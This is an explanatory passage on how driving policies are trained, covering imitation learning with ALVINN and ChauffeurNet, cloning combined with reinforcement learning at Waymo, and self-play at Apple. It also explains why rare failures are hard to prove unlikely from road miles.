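Cars provide far more demonstrations than robot arms because people already drive them. But a driver who rarely makes mistakes provides few examples of how to recover from them. Pomerleau ran into this problem with ALVINN, an early driving system trained by imitation. He altered camera images to look as if the vehicle had moved out of position and paired them with steering that would bring it back. The network could then learn to recover without a person deliberately driving badly.

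Nearly three decades later, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale tried a much larger version of this approach at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), they trained a network on about 30 million examples of human driving. The network received a simplified view of the road and nearby vehicles and predicted where the car should go next, but plain cloning still failed in complex situations.

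The researchers changed some recorded paths so that the car appeared to drift or approach a collision. They added penalties for predicted paths that hit something or left the road. They sometimes hid the car's past movements so that the network couldn't simply continue them. These changes made the policy more robust in simulation, and the researchers then demonstrated it in a real car.

ChauffeurNet learned without trial and error, but it used information that ordinary demonstrations lacked. The researchers had to specify which outcomes were bad and create situations where the policy could learn to avoid them.

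In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu and colleagues at Waymo went a step further and combined cloning with RL. They trained on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. In simplified form, their objective was

maximize expected reward + λ × average log π(human action | situation)

The reward discouraged collisions and leaving the road. The second term, weighted by λ, encouraged the policy to drive like the people in the recordings, which could preserve ordinary driving habits that the simple reward didn't cover.

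The researchers tested the policies in simulation and grouped the scenes by how likely a collision was. Cloning worked well in easier scenes that resembled many of the demonstrations. Adding RL helped most in the hardest group, where it reduced failures by more than 38%.

The rarity of dangerous situations explains this pattern. If one arises every 10,000 miles, 100,000 miles of recorded driving contain about ten examples, and the thousands of examples of normal driving influence a cloned policy much more. RL can practice the dangerous situation repeatedly and penalize collisions heavily, even if they were rare in the recordings. But a 38% reduction still leaves up to 62 of every 100 failures.

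*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, then showed that a driving policy could learn without any human driving data. Simulated vehicles learned by driving among one another for 1.6 billion kilometers, about 10,000 times the distance in Waymo's 100,000-mile dataset.

The resulting policy outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including tests with recorded human traffic. In the researchers' own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. It learned from the consequences of its actions, but people still had to build the simulator and write rewards for reaching a destination and driving safely.

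This result is strong evidence that driving policies don't have to begin by copying people, though demonstrations may still be useful. The simulator made it easy for the policy to practice and gave it information about lanes and nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car has to work these out from its sensors. A company without such a simulator might make more progress with recorded driving.

Lu et al. and Cusumano-Towner et al. both tested their methods in simulation, so their results do not show how often the cars would fail on public roads. The studies also do not show how companies train the robotaxis they now operate.

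Reliability is also hard to prove in real driving. If serious failures occur independently at a constant average rate, a company would need to drive about three million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles. One successful trip shows that a car can drive, but it provides almost no evidence about failures that rare.
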